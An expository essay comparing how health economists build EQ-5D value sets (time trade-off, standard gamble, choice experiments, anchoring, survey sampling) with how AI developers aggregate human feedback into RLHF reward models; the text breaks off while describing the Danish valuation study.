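# Health State Valuation Surveys and the Design of Population-Level AI Rewards

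## Health value sets and aggregate AI rewards

A health value set is a table or formula that assigns a number to every state of health a questionnaire can describe, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Researchers build one for a country by surveying a sample of its public about which health problems matter most to them. Health agencies then use the numbers to decide which treatments to fund. An aggregate AI reward is a single training target meant to represent the preferences of many people. Developers collect human judgements of an AI system's outputs, reduce them to one score, and train the system to raise that score. In both cases, researchers or developers turn many people's differing preferences into one set of numbers, and an institution acts on those numbers for everyone, including people who were not consulted.

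The EQ-5D, the main questionnaire in health economics, dates from 1990. Since then, health economists have published value sets for many countries, debated the methods in print, and replaced outdated sets. AI developers face several of the same choices with much less precedent to draw on.

### From a questionnaire to a cost per QALY

People completing the EQ-5D report how much trouble they have in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels of severity for each dimension, so it can describe 243 health states (three to the fifth power). The EQ-5D-5L, released in 2009, has five levels and can describe 3,125.

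Researchers write a state as five digits, one for each dimension in that order, with 1 for no problems. In the 3L version, 21232 describes someone with some problems walking about, none with washing or dressing, some problems with usual activities, extreme pain or discomfort, and moderate anxiety or depression. The digits are only labels, so adding them up would be a mistake. 31111 and 11113 have the same sum, but either could be worse, depending on whether people would rather be unable to walk or extremely anxious.

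The value set is used to settle that kind of question. The United Kingdom's first one, based on survey data from the early 1990s, starts at 1 and subtracts 0.081 for any departure from full health, a further 0.123 for moderate pain and 0.071 for moderate anxiety, so the state 11122 has a value of 0.725. The survey team asked people about only 42 of the 243 states, and a statistical model provided the values for the rest.

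Values can fall below zero, because some people judge some states to be worse than being dead. How far below depends on the survey and the model. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared two value sets for the 5L version, one published for England in 2018 and a new one for the whole UK. The worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.285 in the first and −0.567 in the second. When they used the new UK set to score a 2017 health survey of adults in England, only 1.2% of respondents had values below zero.

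Health economists combine these values with time. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by the value of the state a person lives it in, so five years at 0.7 is 3.5 QALYs. If a new treatment would raise the same patient to 0.9 for those five years, the total would be 4.5 QALYs, a gain of one. The treatment's incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is its extra cost divided by the extra QALYs, so if it costs a hypothetical £20,400 more than existing care, its ICER is £20,400 per QALY.

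The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, uses the ICER to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. When a condition is severe enough, committees multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). In the example, this would cut the ICER to £17,000 or £12,000. The decision therefore depends on NICE's judgement about severity as well as the public's answers.

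The same example shows how the value set can change how cost-effective a drug looks, even when the drug's effects stay the same. If a new survey puts the patient's untreated state at 0.8 instead of 0.7 and leaves the treated state at 0.9, the gain halves to 0.5 QALYs and the ICER doubles to £40,800. But a different drug that gives someone one more year of life in that untreated state now gains 0.8 QALYs instead of 0.7, so it looks like better value.

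### How human feedback becomes a reward

Developers of large language models first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In a common approach, hired workers then write example answers for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows, in three steps. First, people compare pairs of the model's outputs and say which they prefer. Second, the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each output. Third, the developer trains the language model further to produce outputs with higher scores.

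Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, with the help of only about 40 contractors. OpenAI recruited them through crowdsourcing websites and screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups.

The usual formula for the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in their survey of the field. If two outputs have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

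1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. The reward model must also estimate scores for outputs nobody compared, just as the health economists' model estimates values for health states beyond the 42 surveyed.

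Now suppose 55 of every 100 people prefer A. A's best-fitting lead is about 0.2, whether everyone is close to indifferent or two groups have strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues object to this. The standard method treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared opinion, so when people actually disagree, fitting the reward means implicitly choosing between them.

The third step can enlarge a small lead. Developers train the model to score highly but penalise it for drifting too far from the starting model, and a setting usually written β controls how hard the training pushes towards a high score. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and 55% of the people who judged the answers preferred A. In an idealised calculation, the trained model gives A 55% of the time when β is 1 and about 88% of the time when β is 10.

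A second route is for the developer to write down principles for how the system should behave, in a document called a constitution or specification, and then train the system on judgements of how well its outputs follow them. The public can contribute at the drafting stage if the developer asks people to propose principles or vote on them. Preferences still have to be combined, but at a different stage. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself the product of aggregating people's views about principles, and that somebody still has to use discretion when two principles conflict. In its constitution for its Claude models, for instance, Anthropic instructs them to weigh people's autonomy, protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment, among other things. Unlike a value set, which states its exchange rates to three decimal places, an instruction to weigh considerations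 leaves the rates to be worked out case by case, which is more flexible but much harder to inspect.

### The choices both fields face

The table sets the new UK value set beside a reward that a developer trains by RLHF.

| Choice | Health value set | Aggregate AI reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is described | 3,125 states on five fixed dimensions | Outputs to any prompt, with no fixed list |
| Who is asked | A representative sample of 1,200 UK adults | Whoever the developer recruits, often paid contractors |
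| How | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | Choices between two outputs |
| How answers are combined | A statistical model of the average value | One reward model fitted to everyone's choices |
| Who checks the result | A steering group and a separate quality control team | Mainly the developer |
| Who adopts it | NICE, after a public consultation | The developer |
| When it is revised | No fixed date; the previous UK data were over 30 years old | Whenever the developer retrains |

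The row on combining answers describes an ethical choice, though it is the easiest row to mistake for a technicality. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Health Policy?*, trace health economists' use of the mean to utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare and lets strong preferences count for more. A planner could instead aim at the median, or at a lower point in the distribution to favour the people who fare worst. Each aim would reflect a different ethical position and require different statistics. Fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons is also an ethical choice about how to combine people's preferences.

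Health value sets undergo much more checking than aggregate AI rewards. The steering group for the new UK set included academics and representatives of NICE, the health service, the health department and EuroQol, the non-profit foundation that develops the EQ-5D. Specialists outside both the study team and the steering group reviewed the protocol, examined the data at points fixed in advance and tested whether they could reproduce the modelling. NICE had asked for stricter safeguards after reviewers raised concerns about the 2018 set for England. It consulted on the new set in April 2026 and, as Cheng and colleagues report, has required it for standard analyses of treatments for adults since 27 August.

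The nearest equivalent for AI is a proposal to label medical tools with their priorities. A group led by the Harvard physician Isaac Kohane wants these labels because one tool may favour saving money and another aggressive treatment (University of Minnesota Consortium, *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*). According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a label could show that a model makes the same choice as most insurers in cases where most patients would choose differently. But when Basu took up the idea in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (March 2026), there were no data to put on the labels.

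The gap may partly reflect how the two professions divide their work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economists as putting most of their effort into estimating what people want, then deriving the best policy from that, whereas engineers typically take the objective as given and work on achieving it. This is a broad generalisation, and RLHF is a partial exception because its objective has to be learned from people. But the generalisation fits the table, where health economists have elaborate procedures for the steps before optimisation.

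### Published work that connects the two

Little published work directly links health valuation to AI training, and none of it appears to apply value-set methods to the reward of a general-purpose AI system. Most lessons for AI are therefore inferences from what happened in health valuation, and they can fail wherever the two tasks differ.

Yu and colleagues come closest to making the connection in general terms. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* review, they describe the EQ-5D and the main survey tasks alongside RLHF, and argue that the older work on measuring utilities (the numbers people attach to outcomes) has lessons for medical AI. For example, competing parties can have utilities that no procedure will reconcile, and the way a question presents information affects the answer. They also recommend writing down the probabilities and values in a decision, even when both are uncertain.

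Yu and colleagues' main example is a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency, and whose family is considering growth hormone. The boy may think a possible two centimetres of extra height is worth the daily injections, while his doctor or the insurer may not. When Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as the doctor, the insurer or the parents, it produced a different argument for each. They leave open whose values a model should hold, and they do not suggest that a national value set would settle this. They point out that health economics has a similar problem, since a value taken from the whole population may not match that of the patient it is applied to.

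*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports a method that learns a person's utility function from about 40 pairwise comparisons. Users compare outcomes of an allocation system and do not have to say which patient should get a particular heart. The researchers then searched for a policy that scored well on the learned function. It reached 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, against 66% for the current US policy. NICE separates the same two tasks, with the public valuing outcomes and analysts working out which treatments deliver them. The percentages measure success by the elicited preferences, so they show that the optimisation worked but not whether the researchers asked the right people.

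A choice between two outputs shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, so a trivial improvement and an important one can look alike in the data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes a dataset of 25,000 judgements of preference strength, collected by asking people how much they would be willing to pay, a method from economics. Models trained with these judgements did better on benchmarks than models trained on choices alone. Time trade-off surveys in health also measure preference strength, using years of life instead of money.

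Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, work in the opposite direction by measuring the priorities that finished models already have. They cite health economists' choice experiments as a precedent. Their test has 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. Labels record whether each recommendation promotes or violates autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. A regression on a series of choices estimates how much weight the chooser gives to each value, much as a value set recovers the weight of pain or immobility. The labels are a weak point because when other physicians redid them, any two agreed only 59% of the time on average.

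The consistency results do not depend on the labels. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the 25 physicians on the panel chose the same recommendation. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent where the physicians were more divided. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range of the physicians' priorities. A patient who asks the same model about a hard decision several times will usually get only one recommendation, though several doctors may well have given both.

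## The questions used to value health states

Few people could put a number on a year of moderate pain, so health economists infer one from what people would give up to avoid it. They may ask whether people would give up years of life, accept a risk of death or forgo the treatment of another group of patients. Converting the answers into a value requires a theory of how people make such choices, and the value will be wrong if people choose differently.

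### The composite time trade-off

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) describes a new value set built entirely from one task, the composite time trade-off (cTTO). An interviewer describes a health state and asks a person to choose between two imaginary lives. Life A is ten years in full health, Life B is ten years in the state, and both end in death. If the person prefers A, the interviewer shortens it and asks again, then adjusts its length up or down until the two lives seem about equally good. If ten years in the state seem as good as six healthy years, the state's value is 6/10, or 0.6.

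Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. They trade away all ten healthy years and have none left to give up, so the task cannot value the state below zero. The interviewer then changes Life B to ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, while Life A is still a shorter life in full health. The ten added healthy years, called lead time, give the person more years to trade. If the person judges four healthy years equal to Life B, they would give up six healthy years to avoid ten years in the state, so the value is −0.6.

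Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, give one formula for both cases:

v = (T − 10)/10

T is the number of healthy years in Life A, measured on a 20-year window. For the state worse than dead, T is the person's answer, so T = 4 and v = −0.6. For the milder state, the interviewer never mentioned 20 years, so the analyst adds ten healthy years to the start of both lives. Ten healthy years followed by ten in the state equal 16 healthy years, so T = 16 and v = 0.6. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years in steps as small as half a year, so values come in steps of 0.05.

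The two-part design was a response to earlier trials that used lead time for every state. In those trials, many people traded away all the time on offer even for states that were clearly not severe, and many rushed. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, kept the lead time only for people who needed it and tested the result on 121 people in Rotterdam. Almost all of them (95%) found the task easy to understand, but 60% had difficulty deciding exactly where the two lives became equal. A value of 0.65 may therefore come from someone who would have accepted 0.55 or 0.75 just as readily.

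T cannot fall below zero, so no answer can produce a value below −1. A person who reaches T = 0 would rather die today than live ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. Their true value could be −1 or much lower. The floor depends on how much lead time the interviewer offers. One of the earlier trials put ten healthy years before only five in the state, which lowered the floor to −2, and 11% of respondents valued the state 53555 below −1.

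Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) planned, in their protocol *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, to treat −1 as "−1 or lower". They chose a Tobit model, which uses the other answers to estimate how low the cut-off ones would have gone. Before lead time came into use, researchers often obtained extremely negative values and compressed them into a range ending at −1, using rules that Janssen and colleagues call arbitrary.

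### Duration and time preference

Dividing six by ten gives the right value only if a person would give up the same proportion of any length of time. Someone who would give up four years out of ten must also be willing to give up eight out of 20, or about five months out of one year. Economists call this constant proportional trade-off, and it lets them apply an answer about ten years to an illness that lasts six weeks. Krabbe (2013), in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, considers the main drawback of the time trade-off to be that a state's value must not depend on how long the state lasts. A person might tolerate severe pain for a week but find ten years of it worse than death, and a single number cannot represent both opinions.

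The lead-time question also requires additive independence, which means that the ten bad years must have the same value whether or not ten healthy years come first. This may not hold, because some people might find a decline after a good decade especially hard, and others might feel they had already had their share of good health.

The simple formula also counts every year equally. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, set out the more general version. Let L(t) be the value a person puts on t years of healthy life. The value of the milder state is then L(6)/L(10), and the value of the state worse than dead is

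(L(4) − L(10)) / (L(20) − L(10))

If every year counts the same, these reduce to 0.6 and −0.6. If each year instead counts 5% less than the one before, the same two answers give 0.66 and −0.90. In the first case, the simple formula makes the state look worse than the person thinks it is, because the years they gave up were the last four of ten, which mattered less to them. In the second case, they gave up six fairly near years to avoid ten distant ones, so they must dislike the state more than the simple formula implies.

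Lang and colleagues measured time preference in 150 people in the UK and found that more than 80% gave future years less weight. In one of their two groups, correcting for this lowered the average value of the worst state, 55555, from −0.34 to −0.92, but barely changed the value of the mild state 11221, from 0.84 to 0.85. Before the valuation questions, they also asked roughly half of the participants to imagine their lives in 10 and 20 years, hoping to make them give the future more weight, but this made no detectable difference. Standard value sets use the uncorrected formula, so their values for severe states partly reflect respondents' impatience.

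### The standard gamble, rating scales and the person trade-off

In the standard gamble, the interviewer offers a choice between staying in a health state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills. The interviewer varies the chance of success, p, until the person finds the two options equally good. Under expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Full health is valued at 1 and being dead at 0, so the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (Wiedermann and Frick, 2014), someone who is indifferent at an 80% chance of success gives the state a value of 0.8.

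Survival lasts equally long in both options, so the value of those years cancels out and time preference doesn't affect the result. But the result does depend on attitude to risk. A person who hates gambling with their life might insist on a 95% chance of success, and the formula would then score a bad illness as mild.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tried to remove such effects using prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose under risk. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they give small probabilities too much weight. If losses count λ times as much as gains and the person judges probabilities correctly, the corrected value is

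p / (p + λ(1 − p))

Among 97 students, the median loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 2. Correcting for this would lower a standard gamble answer of 0.8 to 0.67. Loss aversion raises time trade-off values too, because giving up years feels like a loss. After the full correction, the standard gamble and the time trade-off no longer gave significantly different values.

That agreement is encouraging but does not establish that the corrected numbers are right. The correction works only if people see the illness as their starting point and the treatment as a departure from it, which Lipman and colleagues had to assume. The correction also lowered the time trade-off value of the mild state 21211 from 0.665 to 0.492, although its value in the Dutch national value set is 0.876. The students were young and healthy, and Lipman and colleagues call for more testing.

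A visual analogue scale involves no sacrifice. The person marks a health state on a line, typically from 0 for the worst health they can imagine to 100 for the best. If they also rate being dead and full health, the analyst can rescale the answer:

v = (rating of state − rating of dead) / (rating of full health − rating of dead)

If a person rates the state 60, dead 20 and full health 100, the state's value is 0.5. The calculation doesn't involve risk or time preference, but it assumes that a step from 40 to 50 means as much as a step from 80 to 90. Wiedermann and Frick question this assumption because people avoid the ends of the line, their marks depend on which other states they see, and "worst imaginable" means different things to different people. They conclude that the ratings show only how a person ranks the states.

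AI developers who collect scores face the same difficulty. *PEBS* (2026) describes annotators who compress a 0–100 scale, stretch it or start from a different baseline. One annotator's increase from 60 to 70 may represent as large an improvement as another's increase from 30 to 90. A reward model that pools the scores without adjusting them fits an average that may not resemble any actual annotator.

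In the person trade-off, respondents choose between two health programmes of equal cost for other people, rather than between outcomes for themselves. Suppose one programme gives 100 healthy people an extra year of life, and the other restores n chronically ill people to full health for a year. If a healthy year is worth 1 and a year with the illness is worth v, each cure is worth 1 − v, and the programmes are equal when v = 1 − 100/n. Someone who is indifferent at n = 250 gives the illness a value of 0.6.

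This arithmetic adds up benefits across people, with no extra weight for saving a life or helping the worst off. Many respondents do care about these things, so their answers reflect both how bad they think the illness is and what they think is fair. Wiedermann and Frick note that people often refuse the task because they do not want to discriminate between patients. The mixture may be useful to planners, who have to make such decisions, but it is a poor measure of how bad the illness is for the person who has it.

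### Choice experiments and the Bradley–Terry model

In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), respondents see two health states, such as severe pain and being unable to walk, and say which is better. They do not have to find the point at which two options seem equally good, and many can do the task online without an interviewer. But each answer provides less information, because it does not show how much better one state is or how many years of life the difference is worth.

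The analyst gives each state a utility U, usually by starting from full health and subtracting an amount for each problem. The 5L version needs 20 such amounts, one for each of the four levels of problems on each of the five dimensions. People do not always choose the state with the higher U, because they get distracted or care about things the description leaves out. The usual model therefore adds a random amount to each utility and predicts that the person picks the higher total. If the random amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing A over B is

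P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula described above for RLHF, with utilities in place of reward scores. Rawat identifies the two as the same model, which economists call a binary logit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the AI version from the same random utilities.

Krabbe traces both models back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who modelled paired comparisons in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry, and later Luce, replaced Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one, and the economist Daniel McFadden developed the model further while studying decisions about freeway routes. By 1970, health researchers had already suggested using Thurstone's method to value health states. Today the two models differ mainly in how U is built. Health economists add up 20 numbers that anyone can inspect, whereas a reward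 model computes its score from the text with a large neural network.

### Why choices alone fix neither a zero nor a common unit

If U_A is 2 and U_B is 1, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. It predicts the same for utilities of 102 and 101, because it depends only on the difference between them. No number of choices between health states can therefore show which states fall below zero, the value of being dead, even if respondents rank all 3,125 states perfectly.

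The problem is worse in RLHF. A DCE puts all health states on one scale, so only one constant is missing. People who label AI outputs compare different answers to the same prompt, so the zero is arbitrary for each prompt separately, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If a medical answer scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the medical answer does not necessarily answer its prompt better than the poem does.

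The missing constant can also vary from person to person. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), adding the same amount to all of someone's options changes none of their choices, even if the amount is random. Someone who finds every option very bad can therefore make the same choices as someone who finds them all very good.

The unit of measurement is uncertain too. In the logistic model, the analyst measures a gap in utility relative to the randomness in people's choices. Suppose two people think A is better than B by the same amount, but one is careful and picks A 90% of the time, while the other is distracted and picks it 60% of the time. The formula gives a gap of 2.2 for the careful person and 0.4 for the distracted one, as though the first cared about five times as much.

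*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that multiplies the gap in value between two options by a number for how reliably each person chooses. If everyone shares the same underlying values, statisticians can compare people's choices to tell who is more reliable. If their values differ, statisticians can estimate only the product of reliability and strength of preference, so they can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

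Even near-unanimous choices can mislead about how large an improvement is. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the formula rates the two improvements as about the same size.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) treats pairwise choices as evidence of which option ranks higher, but not by how much. The usual approach assumes that mistakes follow a logistic curve, so the size of the gap between two options can be inferred from how often each is chosen. If that assumption is wrong, the choices are reliable evidence only of order. Few preference datasets allow a direct check, since most contain just one comparison of each pair.

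### How health economists add an anchor

An anchor is a fixed point on the scale with a meaning outside it. Health values need two anchors, because being dead sets the zero and the distance from there to full health sets the unit. The time trade-off includes both. The 2018 value set for England, described in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, combined time trade-off answers with choices from a discrete choice experiment (DCE) in one model.

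As a simplified example, suppose a DCE puts full health at 0 and the worst state at −6, in arbitrary units, and a time trade-off survey gives the worst state a value of −0.5. On the QALY scale, where full health is 1, the six DCE units span 1.5, so each unit equals 0.25 and a state at −2 has a value of 0.5. The DCE choices determine the relative spacing between states, and the single time trade-off value sets the scale.

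Researchers can also put length of life into the choices themselves. In Feng, Hole and colleagues (2018), *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, one set of respondents chose between, for instance, four years in one state and seven in another. The model for such choices is

u = βt + λxt

Here t is the number of years, β is the benefit of a healthy year, and λx is the harm from a year of health problems x. When t is zero, u is zero whatever the state, which places dead at 0. The value of a state is u for a year in it divided by u for a healthy year, or 1 + (λ/β)x. If β is 0.5 and λx is −0.2, the value is 0.6. Dividing by β also sets a healthy year at 1, so if people answered twice as erratically, both numbers would halve and the value would still be 0.6.

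This solution has drawbacks. The model again assumes that value rises in proportion to time. Each choice also contains 12 pieces of information, and about 70% of these respondents said they sometimes did not know which option to choose. That share fell to about half with a simpler task in the same study, which always compared a health state with a shorter healthy life. The model also gives values only for the sample as a whole, not for each person.

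The choice of anchor can affect every value in the set. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020) tried four ways of anchoring values in 349 interviews with UK adults, who valued states for themselves and for a ten-year-old child. They used the time trade-off, rating scales, choices with duration, and a short series of choices between ten years in a state and immediate death, which located each person's boundary between states better and worse than dead. In the time trade-off, respondents valued the worst state below dead for themselves and about equal to dead for the child.

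One possible reason is that people are reluctant to shorten a child's life, even to spare the child a terrible illness. In the worked example, raising the worst state's value from −0.5 to 0 would raise the value of the state at −2 from 0.5 to 0.67. This reluctance would therefore make moderate problems look milder, even though people's views of those problems had not changed.

Anchors make different people's answers comparable partly by setting the distance between dead and full health at 1 for everyone. One person may have far more to lose by dying than another, but both losses count as 1. Health economists can defend this as a form of equal treatment, but it is still a moral decision, made before any choice about how to average the answers.

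### What could anchor an AI reward

A reward doesn't always need a fixed zero. If a developer only wants a model to give the best answer to each prompt, adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best. The zero matters when the developer compares scores with a standard, for example to decide whether any answer is good enough to send.

The unit matters more often. Training pushes harder where the gaps between scores are larger. If the people who compared medical answers were more distracted than those who compared jokes, the medical gaps would come out too small, and training would push too weakly on medical answers. Training also involves trade-offs between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports a run of a standard preference-training method in which 27% of the tracked test prompts scored worse at the end than at the start, even though the overall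 result improved. The same paper proves that no method using only ordinal choices can always find the best model, because such choices do not show whether a gain on one prompt is worth a loss on another.

Money is one possible unit. For the willingness-to-pay dataset in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, five labellers stated how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one, and the researchers trained the difference in reward to match that amount. A five-dollar improvement therefore counts as much as five one-dollar improvements, whatever the prompts. Stating an amount took the labellers only 6–10% longer than simply choosing an answer, but the payments were hypothetical.

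To make the labellers comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by how widely those amounts varied. This prevents a rich labeller from dominating, but it also erases any real difference in how much people care. The researchers could accept that because they aimed to serve only the developer's preferences. A reward meant to represent a population would need a further argument for treating everyone's typical variation as equal. Health economists make a similar assumption when they treat the distance from dead to full health as equal for everyone.

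*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses two fixed thresholds on the reward scale. Suppose the developer sets "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1, then asks people whether an answer meets each standard. If 84% call it acceptable, 50% call it excellent, and opinions follow a normal curve, the average reward and the standard deviation must both be 1. Choices between answers could not have established either number. But the calculation works only if "acceptable" means the same thing to everyone and on every prompt. Vague labels like this make rating scales hard to compare in health.

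A developer might also treat a response such as a refusal to answer as the equivalent of being dead and set its reward to 0 on every prompt, but those zeros would not represent the same value. Refusing to explain how to poison someone is probably the best response available, while refusing to explain how to boil an egg is close to the worst. Being dead works better as an anchor because it is the same outcome whichever illness a person compares it with.

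A person may have no preference to report, whichever of these anchors a question uses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences partly shaped by the question, and some reflect no preference. A labeller with no opinion about two answers can still name a price for the difference, just as the people in Rotterdam who struggled to find the point of equality still gave a number of years.

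Health economists chose length of life as what people give up in these questions because health agencies have to compare treatments that extend life with treatments that improve it. A developer would similarly need to start from the trade-offs the system will face and find something people could give up for either side. Money or the user's time might work for an assistant that answers both medical questions and requests for jokes. But if a system's mistakes can injure people who never used it, the user's willingness to pay would leave out most of what is at stake.

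## Population surveys and who gets asked

A value set should represent a whole country's preferences, but researchers usually build one by interviewing about a thousand people. Where they recruit and who agrees to take part can change the values, even when the questions stay the same.

### The UK survey of 2023

For the new UK value set, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults across England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland between January and September 2023, 1,102 by video call and 98 in person (*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). They offered both options because a pilot had found that people who preferred video differed in age, sex and ethnicity from those who preferred to meet in person. The pilot found no effect of the video format itself on the values.

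In their protocol, Rowen and colleagues set quotas in each nation for six groups: men and women aged 18–40, 41–64, and 65 or over. They set quotas for ethnicity and postcode deprivation only for the sample as a whole. They divided the sample between nations by population, so they planned to interview 1,010 people in England and 33 in Northern Ireland.

The team planned to recruit these people by sending letters to chosen postcodes, posting and advertising on social media, and asking participants to tell others. Anyone interested completed a short screening survey, and the team picked from the volunteers to fill the quotas. Each participant received £50. Nobody can calculate a response rate for a survey like this without knowing how many people saw an advert and ignored it. Rowen and colleagues accepted this limitation to reach a wider range of people.

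In the interview, participants first described their own health on the EQ-5D-5L. They then practised the time trade-off on life in a wheelchair, on a second state that let the interviewer demonstrate whichever half of the task they had not yet seen, and on three EQ-5D states. After this practice, they valued the ten states that counted towards the results.

The design covered 102 states in 12 blocks of ten. Every block contained the worst state, 55555, along with one mild state and eight others. All 1,200 people therefore valued 55555, but only about 100 valued any one of the 96 states in between. A statistical model supplied values for the remaining 3,000 or so states.

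At the end of the interview, the interviewer showed each participant the ten states in the order their answers implied. Participants could flag any state that looked out of place, and the analysts excluded those values without asking for new ones. This lets people withdraw a mistake, but it doesn't detect when someone misunderstood the task and saw nothing wrong with the order.

Jensen, Sørensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Danish EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, used the same procedure and dropped 712 of 10,140 values (7%). Their estimates hardly changed when they put the flagged values back in. This is some reassurance about the UK exclusions, although respondents in a similar survey in the Philippines flagged more, almost 12% of values.

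The finished UK set gives the worst state, 55555, a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 that the 1990s set gives the worst state of the three-level questionnaire. The weights changed more. According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, an analysis by the health economics research organisation OHE, anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for more, mobility and self-care count for relatively less, and pain or discomfort still counts for most.

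The British public may now take mental health more seriously, but OHE cautions that the questionnaire and the valuation method changed as well. Jensen and colleagues note, for example, that the worst level of mobility was "confined to bed" in the old version and is "unable to walk about" in the new one. The new wording describes a milder problem, so mobility could lose weight even if nobody's opinion had changed.

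### What quotas can and cannot guarantee

A quota sets how many people of a given kind the sample includes. A team that needs a certain number of Welsh women over 65 recruits until it has them. This prevents obvious failures, such as a national sample made up mostly of students, but it does not determine which Welsh women over 65 take part. Those who volunteer to discuss illness and death with a stranger on camera may differ from those who don't.

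Suppose that in every quota group, half the people would agree to an interview and would value some state at 0.6, while the other half would refuse and would value it at 0.4. The population average is 0.5, but the survey finds 0.6. The size of the error is

share who refuse × (average of those who take part − average of those who refuse)

or 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The number of interviews doesn't appear in this formula. Interviewing 120,000 people instead of 1,200 would make the estimate far more precise, but it would still be a precise estimate of 0.6.

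Refusals don't bias a survey's average if the people who refuse hold the same views, on average, as those who take part. If the two groups differ, quotas help when the characteristics they cover account for most of the difference. Age and sex probably account for some of it, but people's answers to trade-off questions also depend on things that few quotas cover. Jensen and colleagues cite a Polish study in which people who believed in an afterlife tended to be unwilling to give up any years of life to avoid poor health. A survey could match Poland exactly on age and sex and still get the average wrong by recruiting too many or too few believers.

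A sample can also meet its quotas and still underrepresent some groups. Because the UK quota for ethnicity applied to the whole sample, the team could have met it with non-White participants who were nearly all under 40. The category "non-White" also combines groups that may have little in common. Dividing the 33 people in Northern Ireland among six combinations of age and sex leaves five or six in each. That is enough to give Northern Ireland its proper share of a UK average, but far too few to find out whether people there have different preferences.

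More quotas make recruitment slower and more expensive, so some studies use very few. Yang, Katumba and colleagues (2021), in *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the ‘Lite’ Protocol*, set quotas only for age and sex. They also used a smaller sample than usual and asked each person to value 20 states instead of ten. This provides plenty of data for the model at lower cost, but ten more answers from the same person provide less information about the country than ten answers from someone new.

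### Register draws and a healthy-only sample

Researchers can avoid relying on volunteers if they have a list of the population to sample from. For *An EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Belgium*, Bouckaert, Cleemput and colleagues (2022) selected people at random from the National Register. They drew the sample in stages and in clusters to limit interviewers' travel. Some people were more likely to be selected than others, but the researchers set those probabilities themselves and so could correct for them, which is impossible when people are recruited through a Facebook advert.

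The 892 Belgians in the analysis resembled the adult population in age, sex, region, education, employment and self-reported health. The match on health is especially useful because the questions were about health and few valuation studies set a quota for it. Still, a random draw only decides whom the researchers invite. Those people can refuse, and the formula above applies to refusals as it does to people who ignore an advert.

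The Danish study shows how much refusal can matter. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, drew 4,585 people at random and divided them into blocks of about 500, each representative of the country. The researchers invited one block after another through the secure digital mailbox linked to each resident's personal registration number, then sent reminders or phoned. As the sample grew, they compared it with the population so they could aim later recruitment at underrepresented groups.

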